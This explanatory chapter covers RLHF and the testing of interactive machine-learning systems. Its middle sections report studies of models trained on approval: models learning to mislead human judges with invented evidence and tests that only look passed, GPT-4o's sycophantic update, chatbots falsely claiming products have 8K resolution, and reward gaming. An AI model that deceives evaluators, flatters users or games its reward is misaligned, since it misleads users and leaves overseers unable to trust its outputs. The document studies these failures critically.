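People can also be right about their own work and miss the extra work it creates for others. *Vibe Coding* describes a 2025 report by DORA, a research programme on software development, in which most individuals felt that AI had boosted their work. Automatic records from the company Faros AI showed that the time spent reviewing the same developers' code had risen steeply. By May 2026, Faros AI had records of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output.

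### What satisfaction is good for

These cases don't count against satisfaction as a test when the only goal is to please someone. The experiments with faces, plates and textbooks had correct answers, so the researchers could tell that people's impressions were wrong. There is no correct answer for the owner's holiday picture, so if she has seen a good range of alternatives and still likes it after a month in her hallway, her satisfaction is the best test available.

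Satisfaction with the process also matters, because people abandon tools they dislike or distrust. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a case in which train operators disabled automatic alarms they didn't trust, and accidents rose significantly. An optimiser that takes forty tedious rounds to find excellent pictures is of little use to an owner who gives up after five.

Dissatisfaction is often more informative than satisfaction, because people can be satisfied simply because they missed a flaw, but a specific complaint usually means they noticed something. Suppose half of all product photographs have a serious flaw, and a novice notices 30% of the flaws and wrongly complains about 10% of the good photographs. Her complaint raises the chance that a photograph is flawed from 50% to 75%, while her satisfaction lowers it only to 44%.

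An expert who notices 90% of flaws and wrongly complains only 10% of the time is much more informative, whether she complains or is satisfied. Her complaint raises the chance of a flaw to 90%, and her satisfaction lowers it to 10%. The strength of a satisfied answer as evidence depends on how likely that person would have been to object if something had been wrong. The owner was unlikely to object to a crimson coat on a screen with an orange tint, so her satisfaction that evening was almost no evidence about whether the red was right.

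This supports Ou and colleagues' suggestion that designers should treat experienced users' dissatisfaction as a clue to what a system lacks. If photographers reject every picture of the coat, the program may need a way to straighten the collar or light the buttons, and more rounds with the same five settings won't help. Novices who are content with the pictures can't provide this clue.

Designers can't tell from a low rating alone which feature is missing. The people who corrected the boxes around faces rated the program lower than others did, although it made the same number of mistakes for everyone. The user who insisted on pictures above 90 was sometimes dissatisfied because his standard was high. Designers need to ask users what is wrong, because they can check "the buttons are too dark" against the picture, while "I had to redo too many boxes" is a complaint about the work the user had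 to do.

Even a satisfied owner with the right picture in her hallway can't be sure she found it because of the optimiser. She might have found one she liked as much among twenty rounds of random settings.

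## When human approval becomes the training signal

If the shop owner is too easily pleased, she ends up with one poor photograph. If the people whose approval is used to train a language model are too easily pleased, everyone who uses the model can be affected, because training makes it produce more of whatever they approved.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games. Their method has three steps, which run side by side:

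1. **Collect comparisons.** A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared. The program leaves out the pairs that people can't compare.
2. **Fit a reward model.** A neural network learns to give each moment of a clip a reward, so that the clips people preferred have higher totals.
3. **Optimise against it.** A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to earn as much predicted reward as possible. The new behaviour supplies new clips to compare.

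The second step uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict *P*(A over B), the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B. Each clip's utility is its total reward, and the noise level *λ* is 1.

The network learns by reducing a loss, which measures how badly it predicted people's answers:

loss = −Σ [ *μ*(A) × log *P*(A over B) + *μ*(B) × log *P*(B over A) ]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person preferred A, *μ*(A) is 1 and *μ*(B) is 0, and if she called the clips equal, both are ½. Suppose the network gives A a total reward of 2 and B a total reward of 0, so it predicts an 88% chance that she prefers A. This comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if she prefers A and 2.13 if she prefers B, so training changes the network's rewards much more in the second case.

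Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. A person then has at least a 5% chance of picking the worse clip, however much worse it is, so one careless answer can't distort the rewards too badly.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare two clips, and between 30 minutes and five hours to give all the feedback for a task. They judged less than 1% of what the simulated robots and game-playing agents did. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, even though it was unclear how to write a reward for one by hand. Developers of language models follow the same steps, but people compare written responses instead of clips.

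### What optimisation changes

A rating that measures quality fairly well can become less reliable once developers train a model to raise it. Suppose that approval of a response is the sum of its quality and its surface appeal, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on approval will then be about 1 point above average in quality. If the standard deviation of appeal is instead three times that of quality, a developer who selects for approval will mostly be selecting for appeal, and a response with the same approval score will be only about 0.2 points above average in quality.

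Even so, quality rises slightly in this example. It falls only if whatever makes a response appealing also makes it worse. A sales chatbot has this problem when no television in the shop meets the customer's requirements, because the customer would rather hear that one does. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether a response is correct, whether people approve of it, and whether the reward model scores it highly. If the reward model misjudges what people like, training can lead to responses that people immediately reject. Collecting new human comparisons can correct this, and Christiano and colleagues found that doing so throughout training kept their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. But if people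 approve of a response because they missed an error, they will probably make the same mistake in new comparisons.

### Approved but wrong

Wen and colleagues tested whether training could raise approval without making a model more correct. In one task, a language model read stories of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to questions about them, and argued for its choices. In the other, it wrote short programs to solve set problems. To check correctness, the study compared the model's choices with answers that several people had agreed on without a time limit, and ran each program through a set of tests, 34 on average, that it had to pass.

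The researchers trained the story model against two reward models, a general one fitted to people's choices between chatbot responses and one that imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments like the story model's. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups judged responses from before and after training, without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgements.

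| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong responses approved before training | Wrong responses approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. Readers misjudged 58.5% of the answers produced after training with the task-specific reward model, a higher error rate than the 50% expected from random guessing.

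Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so neither group had become careless. But the story model had become better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The later wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. One passed 27% of the official tests, while the earlier model's wrong program for the same problem had passed 58% but failed the first test a student tried.

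### Was the training realistic?

In a later re-analysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. They inspected the code and found that the program had cut the stories off after fewer than 500 tokens. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models hadn't seen the stories at all. The language model could rarely find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognise one, so training could only make the model's arguments more persuasive.

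Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

They attribute the rise in reward without a gain in accuracy entirely to the missing text, but their own check doesn't support this. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near 50%, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference.

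*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the re-analysis, includes a reply in which members of Wen's team defend their set-up. They say that popular training software often cuts text, and that people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. The second point is reasonable for the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the language model should have to answer questions about a story it can't read.

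Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or the training on programs. About a third of the programming problems were also missing some of their text, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect on those problems. Wen and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that training can produce persuasive errors when neither the model nor its judge can find the right answer, but weak evidence that this happens by default when they can.

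### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say training on *users'* feedback has already done so in products. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Such excessive agreement or flattery is usually called *sycophancy*.

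OpenAI was already training its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

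Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

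OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and users' feedback had convinced the company that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. A copy posted on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), adds that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

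The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings. If people press thumbs-up for flattery during training, they will probably do the same in the trial. The testers had longer conversations and applied a different standard, so their unease could reveal something that the ratings did not.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It has not published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the flattery came from that feedback.

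### Do people prefer flattery?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattering replies affect the people who receive them. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

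In the most realistic of three experiments reported in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. On a scale from 1 to 7, people whose chatbot justified their actions rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They nevertheless rated their chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They were no less likely than the other group to describe their chatbot as objective or fair.

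The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery because the other chatbot was critical rather than neutral. Some of the gap may come from people becoming less sure of themselves, or liking a chatbot less, after it told them they were wrong. The researchers also chose real conflicts that were ambiguous, and nobody established who was at fault. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in disputes where the forum had blamed the person they were playing, and the effects on their judgement were larger. All three experiments measured what people said they would do, so they don't show whether anyone failed to apologise.

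Critics have also questioned using strangers' verdicts as a standard. In a reply quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Cheng and colleagues concede that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They defend the verdicts of people with no stake in the dispute as one standard many users would expect.

Related studies mostly support the finding that people like agreement, with some limits. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that people rated flattering replies higher and were more willing to use a flattering chatbot again, although it made their attitudes more extreme. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses the problem of the critical chatbot by comparing a flattering one with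 a neutral one, and reaches the conclusion in its title.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people were less satisfied with a chatbot designed to be objective than with an ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26), but making the ordinary chatbot more flattering didn't significantly improve either score. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), trust rose as replies went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when they became openly flattering. Training a model on such ratings would favour agreement that people don't recognise as flattery, which is harder to detect than open flattery.

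Noticing sycophancy may not help much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used the same measures of rightness and repair as Cheng and colleagues, and found that labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

### Rating the advice after the purchase

People might give better feedback if they judged advice after seeing its results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a chatbot that helped customers choose among three products. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. A purchase that lacked a required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when a suitable product was available for £400 scored 0.8.

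When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while this score fell below zero. The chatbot learned to say that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), a language model simulates what happens after the customer decides, such as the customer finding out whether the television has 8K resolution, and the rating is given only after that.

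The simulation need not be accurate in every detail. A rating given straight after the conversation depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. If the simulation uses the product's real features and does not take the conversation as input, exaggeration has no effect on the simulated outcome.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the service after deciding what to do, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. Buyers could then keep or return it.

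| Chatbot's training | Rating at once (1–5) | Rating in hindsight (1–5) | Average score of the decision | Share of purchases regretted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

The training used no human ratings, since another language model played the customer. The researchers also gave the participants the requirement they were buying for, and one fact was enough to show whether they had chosen well. But someone whom a chatbot has encouraged not to apologise may lose a friend over several months and never connect the two. Even if she did, she couldn't know what would have happened if she had apologised, just as the developers who misjudged their own speed couldn't see how long the work would have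 taken without AI.

### Other ways to correct the signal

**Helping evaluators find errors** keeps people as the judges but gives them better tools. Wen and colleagues list several, including models that criticise a response and models that debate each other in front of the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. But Wen and colleagues note that most work on such tools has not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, and their own study didn't do so either.

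Wen and colleagues tested an automatic detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write faulty programs, and the detector spotted them almost perfectly. On the models in Wen and colleagues' study, it did little better than guessing. A tool that catches planted errors may therefore miss the ones that training produces by accident.

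With **checkable rewards**, a computer scores the output, so training doesn't depend on human approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct, correctness improved and the models' remaining errors misled people far less often. This works only where someone can supply the right answers or a thorough test. A checkable reward is still a proxy if it covers only part of what the program has to do. Rewarding models for passing the two easiest tests, for example, produced programs that fooled the students.

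Written criteria state what approval might overlook. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. The rule didn't prevent the problem, because nobody measured before release whether the model followed it. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. Such tests should catch another model that flatters in the same way, but they only measure faults that someone has thought of.

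Expert judgement can catch faults nobody has anticipated. OpenAI now says it will block a release over qualitative concerns even when the user data look good. Its testers were right about GPT-4o, but the company doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so it's unclear how much weight their unease deserves. Experts can also miss errors, as the students in the programming experiment did despite knowing the language well. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few responses themselves could be fooled in the same way.

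### What comparisons still contribute

The case for keeping comparisons despite these failures, rather than training only on correct answers and written rules, is that people can recognise qualities they can't define. Christiano and colleagues had no formula for a good backflip, but people could see which of two attempts was better. On some tasks, agents trained on people's comparisons did better than agents trained on the task's own reward. Similarly, a rule against flattery doesn't specify how much praise a good essay deserves or when a grieving person needs comfort more than correction.

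Systems can also exploit written objectives. Wen and colleagues mention two cases that people would have rejected at a glance: a boat in a video game that circled and hit the same target repeatedly to collect points, and a model that wrote barely readable summaries because its reward counted the words they shared with a reference summary.

How much a comparison can contribute depends on what the person can see. A two-second clip shows nearly everything that matters about a backflip, but three minutes with a long story may not be enough to tell whether an answer about it is right, and a conversation about a quarrel contains only one side of it. Developers can use comparisons for tone, clarity and style, where the response contains what the person needs to judge. For a claim about the story or advice about the quarrel, whether the person's approval is justified depends partly on facts she hasn't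 seen, and more comparisons of the same kind won't supply them.

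## Testing whether the method works

The photo editor uses the shop owner's rankings to infer what she likes, but those rankings can't show whether its optimiser helped her find a better picture. To test that, a developer has to compare the optimiser's pictures with pictures from another source, using a measure that the optimiser was not set up to raise.

Researchers have no standard way to test whether an interactive machine learning method works. In *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2022) list how to evaluate interactive systems as one of the field's two major open questions. In *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018) reviewed 19 papers from 2012 to 2017. They chose papers on visualisation and human-computer interaction because they expected these to test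 more than the algorithm, but most evaluated only one aspect of the system.

A developer can plan a fuller test in six steps, all before the first participant arrives:

1. State the need in terms that the system does not optimise.
2. Choose the baselines to compare it with.
3. Choose the measures.
4. Decide how to assign people to the versions.
5. Fix the analysis.
6. Decide what result would count as failure.

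### Stating the need

The coat photograph should show customers what colour coat they will receive. A developer can test this by showing the photograph to shoppers and asking them to pick the coat's fabric from a row of similar reds. The developer doesn't give the optimiser their answers, so it can't have adjusted the photograph to fit them.

The owner's rankings and the program's estimate of her utility are poor tests because the optimiser is designed to raise both. Ou and colleagues compared six interfaces and took rises in both as signs of success, along with a steady trend in computed measures that they call "not true measurements of quality".

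People can also have conflicting goals. *Challenges in Evaluating Interactive Visual Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues, 2020) describes agronomists who used an interactive program to build mathematical models of biological processes. They sometimes gave up accuracy to get a simpler model they could interpret. A test that measured only accuracy would count this deliberate choice as a failure, so the developer should ask users beforehand which goal matters most. The developer should ask again at the end, because users may revise the goal when they see what the system suggests.

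### What each baseline isolates

If people do better with an interactive system than without it, the improvement may come from the algorithm, from their own skill, or from the chance to keep adjusting the result. Boukhelifa and colleagues call this the *attribution problem*. It affects Koyama and colleagues' test of SelPh, a photo editor that learns from its user's editing history. They compared SelPh with a version that lacked its visual feedback, optimisation slider and sorting of search results. Participants preferred the full version, but the comparison can't show which of the three features they liked. The ratings of the results also came from the participants, who may have been rating the experience of using the tool.

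Comparing the real editor with a version that suggests pictures at random isolates the effect of learning. The random version looks the same and collects rankings in the same way, but doesn't use them to pick new pictures. If the real editor brings back the user's favourite so far in each round, the random one should too. Otherwise the real editor could do better just by keeping good pictures in view. Both versions should run for the same number of rounds, and well past the fifth, when the optimiser starts choosing pictures in place of quasi-random selection.

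Comparing a tool's suggestions with random ones can reveal more than comparing them with none. Dabek and Caban had 300 people explore census data with a tool that either did or didn't suggest what to do next. The suggestions significantly improved performance on every task. A third group with random suggestions could have shown whether the advice had to be good or any prompt to look elsewhere would have helped.

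In manual tuning for equal time, people adjust the five sliders themselves for as long as the optimiser takes. This tests whether ranking pictures is a better use of their time. The answer may depend on the task. According to Boukhelifa and colleagues, Amershi's team tested a program that suggests whom to add to a group on a social network. Searching by hand worked well for small groups, while the program worked best for larger and more varied ones.

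A developer can test the algorithm without the photograph's owner by having it edit the photograph using settings that other people liked for similar pictures. If the results are as good as those from the owner's session, the algorithm didn't need her answers.

In the baseline without the algorithm, the owner works as she normally would, perhaps in other software or by photographing the coat again. Manual tuning restricts her to the editor's five settings, so comparing these two baselines shows how much the restriction worsens her results. A developer who wants to claim that the owner and the program work best together has to test each alone, since people and AI together often do better than the people alone but not better than the AI alone.

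Boukhelifa and colleagues warn that people often gain insights from interacting with a system, so testing its parts without that interaction can change what they are able to discover. A developer should therefore also test the whole system.

### What each measure can expose

No single measure catches every kind of error, and some catch errors that others would hide:

| Measure | In a test of the photo editor | Error it exposes |
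|---|---|---|
| Outcome quality by independent judges | Shoppers match the picture to the right fabric without knowing which version produced it | The user likes a picture that doesn't serve its purpose |
| Blind choice against a baseline | The owner chooses between two unlabelled pictures, one from each version | She liked the session or the idea of AI help more than the result |
| Re-rating after a delay | She rates the picture again the next day, on another screen | Her mood, her screen or her relief at finishing affected the first rating |
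| Repeated items | She sees some pairs twice, with left and right swapped | Her answers are inconsistent, or depend on position |
| Effort | The program records minutes, rounds and clicks | A better result took more work than it was worth |
| Continued use | The developer checks whether she still uses the editor a month later | Novelty or politeness raised her first ratings |
| Satisfaction | She fills in a questionnaire after each session | A good result came from a process that she dislikes |

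Effort and use are hard to interpret. Frequent clicking may mean that people enjoy a tool, but Boukhelifa and colleagues point out that constant requests for input also tire them. Someone may keep using a poor editing tool because her shop has already paid for it.

Repeated items also show how large a difference the other measures could detect. If people give the same answer to a repeated pair 75% of the time, and their errors are random and independent, they pick the picture they really prefer about 85% of the time. The optimiser's picture would then win only about 85% of the blind choices, even if everyone preferred it.

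Developers can add a task with a known answer. To test EvoGraphDice, their program for exploring complex data, Boukhelifa and colleagues hid a curved pattern in an artificial dataset and asked people to find it. In a separate study, experts brought their own data, looked first for patterns they already knew, and then explored new questions. For the photo editor, a developer could take a well-coloured photograph, shift its five settings by known amounts, and ask people to restore it. This would test whether people can steer the search to a fixed goal, but not whether the program can learn their taste.

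### How many people, and what would count as failure

Each participant could edit one photograph twice, once with the real editor and once with the random version, then choose blind between the two results. Comparing her own two pictures removes differences in taste between people. She may do better the second time because she has worked out what she wants, so half of the participants, chosen at random, should start with the real editor and the rest with the random version. The developer should describe both versions the same way, because people can perform differently when they believe an AI is helping them.

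If the optimiser adds nothing, its picture should win about 50% of the choices. Suppose the developer decides that it would have to win 65% to be worth building. At the 5% level, a useless optimiser has a 5% chance of producing a significant difference in either direction. With 80% power, an optimiser that really wins 65% of the time has an 80% chance of producing a significant result. The number of independent choices needed is

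*n* = ( (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.65 − 0.5) )² ≈ 85

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula uses a normal approximation; an exact test needs about 90 choices. Detecting smaller advantages takes far more choices, about 194 for 60% and about 783 for 55%.

Asking 17 people to make five choices each would also produce 85 choices, but they would count for less. Someone who likes warm pictures may choose the warmer one all five times, so after her first choice the others reveal little about what other people would choose. If each person makes *m* choices, the effective number is

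effective number = total number of choices / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between choices by the same person. If it is 0.3, the 85 choices give about as much information as 39 independent ones. If each person always makes the same choice, they give only as much as 17. The same problem arises if everyone edits one photograph, because that photograph may happen to suit the optimiser, so it is better for each participant to bring a different one.

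The developer should also decide in advance whom to exclude. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested whether a program could learn people's writing preferences from their edits to its summaries. Of the 76 people they recruited, 64 finished. They excluded 18 for finishing in under five minutes and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, which left 30. The group with the slowest version of the program lost the most people, perhaps because of its loading times. Those who remained in that group may have been unusually patient or, as Gröner and Chiou suspect, unusually uninvolved. A developer can guard against this by also reporting the results for everyone assigned to each version.

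Fixing the analysis also means naming one main measure. If a developer tests five independent measures at the 5% level and accepts a change in any of them as success, a useless optimiser has a 23% chance of passing.

With 90 people, the developer could define three outcomes. If at least 55 people choose the optimiser's picture, the result is significant and the optimiser passes. If 49 or fewer choose it, the 95% confidence interval excludes an advantage of 65%, and the optimiser fails. A count from 50 to 54 is inconclusive. Under these rules, a useless optimiser would fail about 83% of the time.

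### Simulated users

Recruiting participants is slow and expensive, so researchers often test an optimiser on simulated users first. Dennler and colleagues' simulated users make choices using the same formula that the optimiser assumes. Such tests can show that the algorithm works when users follow that formula, but not whether it works for real people.

Simulated users based on language models don't have to follow that formula, but they have their own tendencies. Gröner and Chiou tested their program with both human participants and users simulated by GPT-4o. Each user had to adapt summaries of Wikipedia articles for a particular audience, such as young children or busy managers. One version of the program learned from the last five pairs of original and edited summaries, another kept a written list of the user's preferences, and a third did not learn.

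With simulated users, both learning versions did better than the third after a single edit, then stopped improving. With real people, the version that learned from examples did not improve significantly between the first summary and the last. The version with the list did improve significantly, but Gröner and Chiou distrusted this result because everyone in that group seemed to have mostly cut sentences. They conclude that learning gave people no benefit, in "direct contradiction" to the simulation.

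That conclusion is too strong, since a study with only 8 to 13 people per group could easily have missed a benefit. People and GPT-4o differed more clearly in how they edited. GPT-4o's edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. Gröner and Chiou also found GPT-4o's style more extreme and more consistent, which made it easier to learn. GPT-4o wrote the original summaries, played the user and learned from the edits, so it may partly have been learning its own style.

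GPT-4o is an old model, but studies from 2026 still find problems with simulated users. According to *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), Zhou and colleagues found simulated users too cooperative, and Chen found that simulated customers understate differences between real groups. Seshadri and colleagues found that an AI agent's success rate depends on which simulator the researchers use. A developer could therefore make a system look better by switching to a more agreeable simulator.

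One remedy is to check simulated users against real ones. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses 4,000 real conversations to test whether simulators criticise an assistant when the real user did. This is a useful check on one kind of behaviour, but a simulator that matches people's reactions to existing assistants may still misjudge their reactions to a new one.

How much checking a simulation needs depends on its purpose. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, 2026) distinguishes exploring ideas from confirming them. Adjusting the prompts or the model until simulated users seem realistic can be enough for exploration, but confirming an effect requires data from real people and a statistical correction for the simulation's errors. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a similar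 rule, allowing simulated answers only after they pass calibration and equivalence checks against human ones. Even then, the rule covers averages, not individual behaviour. A simulator that gets the average right could therefore still be a poor test of a photo editor that has to learn one person's taste.

Simulated users can also help prepare an optimiser for real users. Liao and Steimle (2025), in *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*, train an optimiser on varied synthetic users so that it can adapt to a real person in fewer steps. They apply this to a mid-air virtual-reality keyboard. If the synthetic users are unrealistic, the optimiser may start with a poor strategy, but a later test with people can reveal this.

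### A trial of the photo editor

Suppose a developer tests the photo editor on 90 shop owners, each with a photograph of one of their own products. Each owner edits it twice, once with the real editor and once with random suggestions, for twelve rounds each time. The main measure is a blind choice the next morning, under the rules above for passing and failing. The following results are invented:

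| Measure (invented results) | Real editor | Random suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction straight after the session (0–100) | 74 | 66 |
| Average rating of the picture the next morning (0–100) | 63 | 62 |
| Owners who chose this picture blind | 47 of 90 | 43 of 90 |
| Shoppers who picked the right fabric | 71% | 70% |
| Average time | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |

Suppose the 95% confidence interval for the eight-point difference in satisfaction runs from 4 to 12, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The optimiser still failed the test, because only 47 owners chose its picture. The confidence interval for the share who chose it runs from about 42% to 62%, which rules out the 65% the developer wanted but not a smaller advantage.

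The owners might have chosen almost evenly because they couldn't tell the pictures apart. To check this, the developer showed them the same pair again later in the morning, with the sides swapped. If they had been guessing, about 45 would have chosen the same picture twice. In this example 70 did, so most of them probably had a preference, but almost as many preferred the random version's picture as the optimiser's.

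The gap in satisfaction had almost disappeared by morning, so it probably came from the editing session rather than the picture. Perhaps the real editor's later pictures resembled the owners' earlier favourites, which made the editor seem responsive. The developer can honestly advertise a more satisfying way to edit photographs, but has no grounds for claiming that the optimiser produces better pictures. Making satisfaction the main measure now would defeat the purpose of fixing the analysis in advance.

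A simulated user can now help the developer find the fault. The developer can give it fixed tastes, have it answer exactly as the optimiser's model assumes, and run the same twelve rounds. If the optimiser still does no better than random suggestions, it probably needs more rounds or a better algorithm, and the developer should fix this before recruiting another 90 people. If the optimiser does much better than random suggestions, the developer should look at how the real owners' answers differed from the simulated ones, starting with whether the owners changed their minds during the session.
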